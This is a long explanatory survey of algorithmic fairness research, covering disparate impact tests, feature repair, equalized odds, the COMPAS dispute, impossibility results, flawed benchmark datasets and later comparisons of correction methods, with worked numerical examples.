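Zemel, Dwork and colleagues tried to learn part of the distance function together with a safer version of the data. Their method replaces each person's record with a list of probabilities, one for each of several typical profiles called prototypes. It chooses the prototypes to minimise A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y. L_z is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, summed over all prototypes. L_x is the error in reconstructing the original records, L_y is the error in predicting the labels, and the As set each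 term's weight. An impartial body could publish the new records, and lenders could then train any model they liked on them. In the Census Income data, the average probabilities for men and women differed by at most 0.0027 on any prototype. When the researchers reused the new records to predict age, accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the original records, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller. However, equal averages protect only against classifiers that add up the probabilities with fixed weights, and a more flexible classifier might still recover S. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues addressed this by training the representation against an adversary, a second model that tries to recover S from it.

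### The four-fifths rule as a prediction problem

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from a legal test, the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates as a rule of thumb for disparate impact. The rule compares the protected group's selection rate with the favoured group's, and treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants should therefore hire at least 40% of female applicants. Under *Griggs*, an employer that fails the test can still justify the practice.

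To apply the rule to a company that keeps its algorithm secret, Feldman and colleagues proposed that a regulator check how well the other features predict S. If those features can't predict who belongs to the protected group, no algorithm that uses only them can treat the group very differently.

Let the company select a share β of the protected group and a share π of the favoured group. Someone who sees only its decisions could guess that everyone selected belongs to the favoured group and everyone rejected to the protected group. This guess is wrong for a share β of the protected group and a share 1 − π of the favoured group. The average of the two is the balanced error rate, or BER:

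BER = (β + 1 − π) / 2

Tossing a coin gives a balanced error rate of 50%. If the company fails the four-fifths rule, π is at least β/0.8, or 1.25β, and substituting this gives

BER ≤ 1/2 − β/8

Decisions that fail the rule therefore always reveal something about group membership. To certify a dataset, the regulator trains the best available predictor of S on the other features. If the predictor's balanced error rate is above 1/2 − β/8, no algorithm that uses those features and selects a share β of the protected group can fail the rule. When β is 40%, for example, the threshold is 45%.

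The certificate can be wrong if the regulator's predictor is weak, since it may miss information that the company's algorithm finds. In tests on three datasets, Feldman and colleagues wrongly certified only a few cases, all very close to the threshold. A dataset that fails certification shows that some algorithm could discriminate using these features, but not that the company's algorithm does.

Certification also becomes impractical when few people are selected. Suppose a company hires 2% of men and 1% of women, a ratio of 0.5. Guessing applicants' sex from the company's decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.5%, barely better than a coin toss. To certify the data, the regulator would need to show that no predictor gets below 49.875%, which would take an enormous number of records. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves more generally that a high balanced error rate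 alone never rules out disparate impact, so the regulator also needs to know the company's selection rates.

### Repairing the features

If a dataset fails, Feldman and colleagues repair it by changing the features and not the labels, the reverse of massaging. For each feature, the repair ranks people within their own group and replaces each person's value with the median of the groups' values at that rank, which for two groups is the midpoint. This gives all the groups the same distribution while moving the values as little as possible in total.

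Suppose five women and five men take a test with a pass mark of 60:

| Rank within the group | Women's scores | Men's scores | Repaired score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| 2 | 55 | 80 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 45 | 60 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 45 |

Before the repair, one woman and four men pass, so the selection ratio is 0.25. The best possible guess of a person's sex from the score has a balanced error rate of only 20%. After the repair, three women and three men pass, and guessing sex from the score is no better than chance.

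Everyone keeps their rank within their group, so an employer can still tell stronger candidates from weaker ones in each group. But the woman who scored 50 now passes and the man who scored 60 fails. The repair requires each applicant's sex, and it treats a man and a woman with the same score differently. Feldman and colleagues compare it to a Texas law under which the University of Texas admits the top tenth of every high school class. The law uses students' rank within their school instead of within their race, but race and school are correlated.

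A company can also make a partial repair by moving each value only a fraction λ of the way. With λ = 0.5, the woman who scored 50 gets 55, and two women and three men pass. The ratio rises to 0.67, which still fails the rule.

The repair adjusts each feature separately, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. Suppose that people with high incomes usually have large debts in one group and small debts in the other. After the repair, incomes have the same distribution in both groups, and so do debts. But the repair preserves each person's rank within their group, so a high income combined with large debts still indicates the first group to a classifier that uses both features.

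Repair reduced accuracy much more in some data than in others. Feldman and colleagues measured a classifier's accuracy in predicting the original labels as 100% minus its balanced error rate. Full repair reduced accuracy from about 74% to 72% in the Census Income data, but from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance, in the German credit data, where the protected attribute was age. In both datasets the selection ratio started below 0.8, and repair could raise it above that level.

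The census result probably understates the difficulty. The repair works only on features with a natural order, so the researchers deleted all the others, including "relationship", which had strongly indicated sex in earlier studies. The AIF360 toolkit later included the method, though according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025) the toolkit's version handles only protected attributes with two values. The original repair can handle combinations such as race and sex. In the census data, repairing for both at once reduced accuracy about as much as repairing for whichever one alone caused the larger loss.

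### Equal error rates

A selection process can satisfy both the four-fifths rule and demographic parity regardless of whether it selects the right people. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approves the same proportion of each. This could easily happen by accident if the bank had little data on the second group. Second, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups, because its selection rates reproduce that difference.

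Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people who have the same true outcome. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its true positive rate and its false positive rate are each the same in every group. For a lender, borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and borrowers who would default must also have the same chance as each other. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires this only for borrowers who would repay. A classifier that predicts every outcome correctly satisfies both conditions.

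An analyst can achieve either condition by adjusting a finished model's decisions, without access to its features or training. Equal opportunity requires a separate cut-off for each group, chosen so that the same share of good borrowers passes in each group. This resembles reject-option classification, except that the analyst sets the cut-offs using the outcomes of the people approved rather than the gap in acceptance rates.

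Equalized odds is harder to achieve because one cut-off can rarely match two rates at once. Suppose a model approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups, but also 20% of bad borrowers in group A and 40% in group B. If the lender cannot improve its predictions for group B, it can match the rates by making worse decisions about group A. It could randomly refuse one in 15 of the people in group A whom the model would approve, and randomly approve four in 15 of those it would refuse. Group A's rates would then be 80% and 40%, the same as group B's, but nobody in group B would have gained anything. If the model produces a numerical score, the lender needs to choose randomly only among people who score between two cut-offs, but it still cannot be more accurate for any group than for the one it predicts worst.

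### What each rule would cost a lender

To compare the definitions, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best loans, which corresponds to an 82% chance of not defaulting. The researchers imagined a lender that breaks even at this point, so wrongly approving someone costs it 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as wrongly refusing someone. They then calculated its profit under five rules:

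| Rule | What is the same for every race | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each race has its own most profitable cut-off | 100% |
| Race-blind | The cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters approved | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters approved | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all people approved | 69.8% |

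Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people found it much harder than others to qualify under a race-blind cut-off, and easier under demographic parity. The cut-offs for equal opportunity lay between these two and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default less accurately for minorities than for white people, and the lender could not take advantage of the better predictions for white people.

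The ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages, because a real lender's costs would be different. A person with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account but about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. The researchers used the larger figure because it made the differences between the rules clearer.

They also argued that their definitions give lenders the right incentive. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to study a small group whose repayment it predicts badly, so good borrowers in that group are refused loans. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's own profit, which gives it a reason to collect better data. But lenders can also respond by lending more cautiously. In the study, this was the most profitable response to equalized odds, and it made it slightly harder for good borrowers of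 every race to get a loan.

### Different causes, identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between two hypothetical lenders. The first has good evidence about each applicant's finances and improves its predictions by adding points for belonging to the group that repays more often. The second uses only income, which fully determines the chance of repayment but is higher in one group. Most people would accuse the first lender of profiling and find the second much easier to defend.

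The researchers chose the numbers so that group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution in both cases. Both lenders therefore fail equalized odds, and any other test that uses only these three facts must also give them the same result. To satisfy equalized odds, the first lender would have to stop awarding points for group membership, while the second would have to start adding or subtracting points by group. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of causes, which causal definitions of discrimination are meant to supply. Hardt and colleagues concluded that a violation should prompt an investigation, but that neither passing nor failing the test proves whether a lender discriminates.

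### The COMPAS dispute

These definitions became a public issue in May 2016, when ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its reporters matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with arrest records for the following two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that 61% of the people the program rated likely to reoffend were arrested again, and that the program's errors differed greatly between Black and white defendants.

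Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias, as equivant's *Response to ProPublica* records. Both sides relied on the same data:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |

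ProPublica emphasised the last two rows, the false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe emphasised the second row, the positive predictive value (PPV). When the PPV is the same in both groups, a classifier satisfies predictive parity, and a judge can take a higher-risk rating to mean the same thing for every defendant. ProPublica's own analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), had reported PPVs of 59% and 63% and described them as roughly equal. ProPublica replied that this measure reflected the view of the courts that used the program, and that things looked very different to defendants whom the program had wrongly labelled as future criminals.

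ProPublica had counted every score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk, and some critics thought 7 was a more suitable cut-off. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found a substantial imbalance in error rates at that cut-off too. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of charge.

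*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset. The mistake raised the overall rate of rearrest from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. It also distorted the predictive values in the table, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two rival measures are connected by simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people with a base rate p, so that pN of them will reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the program correctly flags

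(1 − FNR) × pN

of them. PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that a program has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

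| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of these) | 350 | 210 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

The program finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The first group has more reoffenders, so the program flags more people there, and the false flags are spread over fewer people who will not reoffend.

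Its developers could remove the difference in false positive rates only by creating a difference in false negative rates. If they kept the PPV at 0.7 and reduced the first group's false positive rate to 12.9%, the program would miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates this way in the COMPAS data would also raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

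Alternatively, the developers could give up predictive parity and use a different cut-off for each group. If both groups had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, 78% of flagged people would reoffend in the first group and 60% in the second. Chouldechova thought this might be the best option in some cases. However, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a flag more seriously in the first group.

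The effect of unequal false positive rates depends on how a court uses the risk score. If everyone rated higher risk served 12 months longer, the rates in Broward County would add an average of 2.6 more months to the sentences of Black defendants who did not reoffend than to those of white defendants who did not reoffend. If the court used the rating to offer drug treatment or other help, the same difference could be an advantage to Black defendants.

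### The impossibility theorem

COMPAS produces scores from 1 to 10, and a yes-or-no rule discards much of this information. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
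- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let p be the group's base rate, y the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of everyone else. Then

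p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, this is possible only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If reoffenders score 70% on average in both groups, for instance, the others must average 30% in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 12.9% in a group with a base rate of 30%. These are the same figures as in the yes-or-no example.

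When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, but that score is useless for telling people apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of scoring, so it applies to a panel of judges as well as to an algorithm. Returning to equal average scores for the two groups as a whole would not avoid the conflict either. If base rates differ, equal averages conflict with calibration, and they also conflict with the two balance conditions unless people with the outcome score no higher on average than people without it.

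Hardt and colleagues could satisfy equalized odds because they did not require calibration. The theorem therefore still allows a classifier to meet a particular definition, but somebody has to choose which one. Chouldechova stressed that this is a social and ethical choice that statistics cannot settle.

### What the definitions assume about the labels

The labels may be wrong for one group more than for another, and the definitions differ in how much they depend on them:

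| Definition | What must be equal or similar | What it assumes about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule | Selection rates | Nothing, but a real difference in base rates does not excuse a gap |
| Individual fairness | The chances of similar people | Nothing directly, but the distance function must be right |
| Equal opportunity | Selection rates among people with a good outcome | People recorded as having a good outcome are representative of those who truly have one |
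| Equalized odds | Selection rates among people with each outcome | Both outcomes are recorded correctly |
| Predictive parity and calibration | Outcomes among people with the same decision or score | Both outcomes are recorded correctly |

In the COMPAS data, the label is a new arrest, while courts want to know about new crimes. Chouldechova cites national figures that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people with no new arrest on record may have reoffended. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, measurements of a program's fairness can be misleading.

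Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom reoffend, but the police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. A program that flagged exactly the people who would be arrested would make no errors when judged by arrest records, so it would satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. But it would flag 75% of the first group's reoffenders and only 50% of the second's, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. It would violate demographic parity by flagging 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, and in this case the gap would indicate a real problem.

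The same is true of any classifier trained and tested on people's decisions. If Franglen's program at St George's had copied the selection panel perfectly, it would have satisfied equalized odds, because the panel's gradings were the labels. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise choosing a reliable outcome before applying their test.

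## 2018 to 2026: the methods and their datasets retested

Researchers had tested most of these methods on the same few datasets and scored them against labels that might be biased. From about 2018, others checked this work and found serious faults in two of the datasets, as well as evidence that one of the simplest corrections often does as well as the elaborate ones.

### Rewarding long hair

Massaging, reweighing and the reductions approach all use the sensitive attribute S to train a classifier that can then make decisions without it. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that such a classifier still treats people according to their sex or race, which it infers from correlated features.

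A simulation included 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. The employer considered only work experience, hiring about 5% of people with nine years of it and 99% of people with twelve. Men averaged 11 years and women five, so the employer hired far more men. The records also included hair length, which did not affect hiring, though women had longer hair on average.

The researchers trained a classifier on 70% of these records, using a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the correlation between decisions and S. On the remaining records, it hired women at 105% of the men's rate. Sex was not one of its inputs, so it raised the women's rate by giving higher scores to long-haired applicants. It turned down several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, and hired some long-haired men with too little experience to have got the job before.

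This follows from a general argument. Suppose an employer has decided what share of the women and what share of the men to hire. It makes the fewest mistakes by hiring those most likely to succeed within each sex, which means setting a separate cut-off for each. A classifier that hires the same shares but different people must replace someone more likely to succeed with someone less likely to. A classifier without access to S can therefore match separate cut-offs but never beat them. It matches them when the other features reveal S completely, and then it in effect treats the sexes differently. When they reveal S only partly, it reorders people within each sex. A developer could improve the classifier's results by adding features that are irrelevant to the job but help to identify women.

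Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. Among the roughly 4,500 applications used for testing, the correction turned 43 acceptances into rejections. Five of these were for women whose other features were more typical of men, although the correction was meant to help women. The correction also could not raise the women's admission rate above 77.6% of the men's. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

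The experiments tested only one correction, which relies on an approximation and sometimes did badly. On the Census Income data, it left the women's rate at 29% of the men's, slightly worse than the 31% from an uncorrected classifier. The general argument does not depend on that correction, but it assumes that the employer knows everyone's true chances and that the original ranking is correct. If the employer had undervalued jobs that mostly women hold, extra credit for those jobs would correct that mistake.

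Lipton and colleagues also do not settle whether an employer may lawfully use separate cut-offs, which openly treat groups differently, as these methods were meant to avoid doing. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that a correction to graduate admissions may favour applicants in human-computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over applicants in machine learning. This would put women who choose the male-dominated field at a disadvantage and could discourage others from entering it.

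### The German codebook

The German credit dataset, on which Pedreschi and colleagues tested their first discriminatory rules, remained popular. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to 2021, of which 35 used it. Only Census Income, also known as Adult (118 articles), and COMPAS (81) were more common.

In 2019 Ulrike Grömping showed that the codebook everyone had relied on was wrong. The old version, of which the University of Iowa keeps a copy, has one code for women who are divorced, separated or married and another for single men. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the file, single men in fact share a code with non-single women, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex. Fabris and colleagues add that the old codebook reversed the two values for foreign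 workers. The corrections change what the early papers were measuring:

| What the early papers took it to be | What it was |
|---|---|
| Non-single women | Non-single women and single men together |
| Single men | Some other group, since single men have a different code |
| Foreign workers | People who were not foreign workers |
| A decision to grant or refuse credit | A record of whether the borrower kept to the loan contract |

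The extended lifts are still correct as arithmetic, and the redlining theorem does not depend on any dataset. But the 13 "women" without checking accounts who wanted used cars, the group with a lift of 4.15, were a mixed group of women and men. So were the "non-single women", 60% of whom situation testing had found to be at a disadvantage. In the example where 20% of foreign workers had bad ratings and none of the others did, the difference is now reversed.

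Most importantly, the last row of the table shows that the file is a sample of loans the bank made in 1973 to 1975, so it contains no refusals. As with the 827 loans from the data mining contest, a high extended lift therefore cannot show that a bank discriminated. This applies even to the rules about people over 52, whose ages the correction does not change.

The file is distorted even as a record of repayment, because whoever compiled it included far more bad loans than a random sample would contain. Suppose 6% of a group and 3% of everyone in its context default, so that the lift, the ratio of the two rates, is 2. If the sample contains ten times as many defaulters per good borrower as the population does, the rates become 39% and 24%, and the lift falls to 1.65.

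Researchers were slow to adopt the correction. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still use the file to identify applicants' sex, and *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports 310 women and 690 men in it. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) uses the file partly because of its "clear encoding", though to check descriptions of applicants rather than to measure discrimination.

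### Why $50,000 was an unusual place to draw the line

Adult has no comparable coding error, but its prediction task uses an unusually high income threshold. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the file to a 1994 US population survey and rebuilt it with each person's exact income. The standard task is to predict who earned more than $50,000, when the median income that year was $26,000. About 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than the threshold, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. An ordinary logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% for women and 91.4% for Black people, whereas models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

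Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and, at each value, tested the learned representations of Zemel and colleagues, the reductions approach, and separate cut-offs for each group. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. The small accuracy losses that Kamiran and Calders and many later researchers reported on Adult are therefore partly due to the $50,000 threshold chosen for that dataset in the 1990s.

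As replacements, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from a larger census survey, covering income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. The tasks have between 0.6 and 3.2 million records each for 2018 alone, and researchers can run them for any state and for each year from 2014. On the income task, the researchers compared two corrections, applied either to the whole country or state by state. The gap here is between white and Black people:

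| Correction | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Separate cut-offs | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Nationally, the learned representations lowered accuracy by three points and barely narrowed the gap, a much weaker result than Zemel and colleagues had reported on Adult. Results differed greatly between states. Separate cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others, and a classifier that achieved parity in one state often failed to do so in another. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their gaps hardly changed.

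The new tasks use only American data, and like Adult they record facts about people's lives rather than decisions others made about those people. Researchers have mostly used them alongside Adult rather than in place of it. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026), for example, tests a new method on Adult and two of the new tasks.

### Which method works best?

Small datasets also make methods hard to compare. Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 200 people from the German file, 62 of them in the protected group, and it accepts about 70% of each group. The standard error of the gap between the two acceptance rates is 7 percentage points, so the same classifier could easily show gaps 10 points apart on two random test sets.

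Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared methods of all three kinds in 2019. According to *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), they found that many methods' performance depended on how the data were split into training and test records. In *FairPrep* (2019), Schelter, He and colleagues replied that much of this instability came from running the learning algorithms without tuning their settings. They also found that how researchers clean the data can change how well a correction works. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, likewise reports that inconsistent data preparation and splits made comparisons in earlier papers unfair.

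*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identified two further problems. Researchers often compared a correction that allowed some remaining difference in error rates with post-processing that allowed none, a stricter goal that reduces accuracy more. They also compared corrections built on different underlying models. Suppose a corrected set of boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, is 80% accurate, while a logistic regression with adjusted cut-offs is 77% accurate at the same level of fairness. The three-point difference may arise because boosted trees predict better, rather than because of the correction.

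To separate the two effects, Cruz and Hardt reverse the correction, which they call unprocessing. They take the corrected model's scores and choose the cut-off for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If the corrected trees then reach 82% accuracy, and plain boosted trees do too, the correction has not improved the scores, and the right comparison is with plain boosted trees with adjusted cut-offs.

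They trained about 11,000 models on the five new census tasks and a survey of medical spending. On each task they ran four ordinary learning algorithms and five corrections in 20 combinations, with 50 settings each. They aimed for equalized odds across four racial groups, with varying amounts of difference allowed. For each task they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, then adjusted only its cut-offs.

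That model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error, on every task. Among the corrections, in-processing did best and preprocessing did poorly. One version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as plain boosted trees.

The other methods may still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, a preprocessing or in-processing method produced the winning model and had apparently improved its scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have helped. They show that once the scores are good enough, the only correction needed is a separate cut-off for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved in 2016 that this is nearly optimal when a model predicts about as well as its features allow, and Ding and colleagues had conjectured that no method would do better on the new tasks.

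The study covers only tables of survey data, not images or text, and one family of fairness goals. A larger restriction is that separate cut-offs require knowing each person's S when the decision is made. An organisation that cannot use S at that point can learn from the comparison how much accuracy it may be giving up, but not which of the remaining methods to choose.

More recent studies leave the ranking partly open. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes in-processing as typically giving the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because it pursues both together. That agrees with Cruz and Hardt's ranking of the corrections but not with their main result, and their experiments are better evidence than this general argument. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports that preprocessing lacks standard tests, and it provides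 software for them.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares all three kinds of method, but only on artificial records generated with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about any one person. On these records, reweighing consistently worked better than Feldman and colleagues' feature repair. The researchers attribute this to their uniform data preparation, which did not meet the repair's assumptions, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

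### The small groups return

Cruz and Hardt compared people by race alone, so their tests could have missed intersectional discrimination, for instance against Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues took up this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). Like the researchers who used rule mining in 2008, they looked for a way to find a small group that fares badly when nobody knows which group to check.

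Extended lift had drawn attention to groups of two or three people. Kearns and colleagues instead multiply the difference between a subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, and require the product to stay below a limit. In a file of 1,000 people, a group of two whose rate differs from the overall rate by 70 percentage points gets a score of 0.0014 (0.002 × 0.7). A group of 300 whose rate differs by 5 points gets 0.015 (0.3 × 0.05), more than ten times as much. This weighting keeps an auditor from pursuing differences that are due to chance, but it can also let severe treatment of a very small group pass.

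Kearns and colleagues also search a different set of subgroups, defined only by protected attributes, because an outside auditor may not see the other features. Their method could find the subgroup of older married women, but not the subgroup of older married women who want a used car.

With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 262,144 subgroups that specify every attribute, and far more if some can be left open. The number of records needed grows only slowly with the number of attributes, provided the auditor limits how complicated a subgroup's definition may be. But Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally as hard as a standard problem in learning from noisy data, for which no fast method works in every case. The same proof leads to a practical method, because ordinary learning algorithms often do well on problems that are hard in theory. An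 auditor can train a model to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes, and any pattern it finds describes a subgroup.

To correct a classifier, the researchers extended the game between a learner and an auditor from the reductions approach. In each round, the auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation instead of checking a fixed list of groups, and the learner retrains in response. In a test on the Communities and Crime data, the method made false positive rates approximately equal across all subgroups that a linear formula over 18 protected attributes could define, while the classifier remained useful. Each record in that dataset describes a community, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would treat individual people.

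Kearns and colleagues also found that standard learning methods produced such hidden violations on real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found them common even after reweighing, adversarial training or post-processing had equalised the main groups. An analyst could address them by setting a separate cut-off for every subgroup, but would need enough people in each one to do so reliably.

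### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The comparisons above all measure accuracy as agreement with the recorded labels. Kamiran and Calders had proved that, by this measure, narrowing the gap must reduce the accuracy of an otherwise perfect classifier. Wick, Panda and Tristan point out in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers are inconsistent when they cite biased labels as a reason to correct a classifier, then use the same labels to measure how much accuracy the correction loses.

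Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. The employer's records label the men correctly but mark 20 of the qualified women as unqualified. Three classifiers all accept the 50 qualified men and differ only in which women they accept:

| Women accepted | Gap | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 recorded as qualified | 20 points | 100% | 90% |
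| All 50 who are qualified | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| The 30, plus 20 picked at random from the rest | 0 | 90% | about 86% |

Measured against the records, closing the gap seems to lower accuracy by 10 points, but the second classifier's true accuracy rises by 10. The third classifier scores the same as the second on the records, yet it is less accurate than having no correction. Only 20 of the 70 women it picks from are qualified, so it accepts about six qualified women and 14 unqualified ones. The correction improves accuracy here only if more than half of the added women are qualified.

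The gain also depends on the groups having equal base rates. If the records were right and only 30 women were qualified, accepting 50 would lower true accuracy from 100% to 90%, the same drop as when accuracy is measured against the records.

Wick and colleagues tested the idea by simulation, since real datasets rarely include unbiased labels. In one set of experiments, they treated the COMPAS records as true, selected people so that both groups had the same base rate, and then added bias to the labels. Fairer classifiers were more accurate when scored on the original labels, and their advantage grew with the bias, although they sometimes looked less accurate when scored on the biased labels. When they kept the unequal base rates, fairness reduced accuracy at low levels of label bias and improved it only once the bias was large.

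They also left qualified members of the protected group out of the training records. Reweighing and an in-processing penalty then overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. A penalty calculated on extra, unlabelled records avoided this, but the researchers had assumed that nobody was missing from those records. NeurIPS published the paper in 2019. Its reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

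Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can recover the best possible classifier from biased records under certain conditions. Suppose that classifier would accept 90 people in the disadvantaged group, 60 of whom are qualified. If two-thirds of the group's qualified members are missing from the records, only 20 of those 60 remain, along with the 30 unqualified people. An ordinary learning algorithm then makes fewer errors on these records by rejecting all 50 than by accepting them.

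Equal opportunity, which requires the same acceptance rate for qualified people in both groups, can prevent this. An algorithm that refused everyone in the disadvantaged group would have to refuse everyone in the other group as well, which causes many errors if that group is large. The best classifier still meets the constraint on the biased records, because the missing people are a random sample of the qualified ones. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η the best classifier's error rate and β the share of the group's qualified members who remain in the records. The algorithm recovers the best classifier if

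(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

In the example, η and β are both one-third, and the condition holds as long as the disadvantaged group makes up less than three-quarters of the population. If the group makes up at most a quarter and η is below one-third, recovery works no matter how many of its qualified members are missing or mislabelled, unless all of them are.

Other corrections are less reliable. If half of a group is qualified but half of its qualified members are missing from the data, only a third of those who remain are qualified. Demographic parity would then force the classifier to accept unqualified people. Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong. In the job example, a perfect classifier, which accepts all 50 qualified women, would appear to have a false positive rate of 20/70, or 29%, for women and zero for men, so equalized odds would rule it out.

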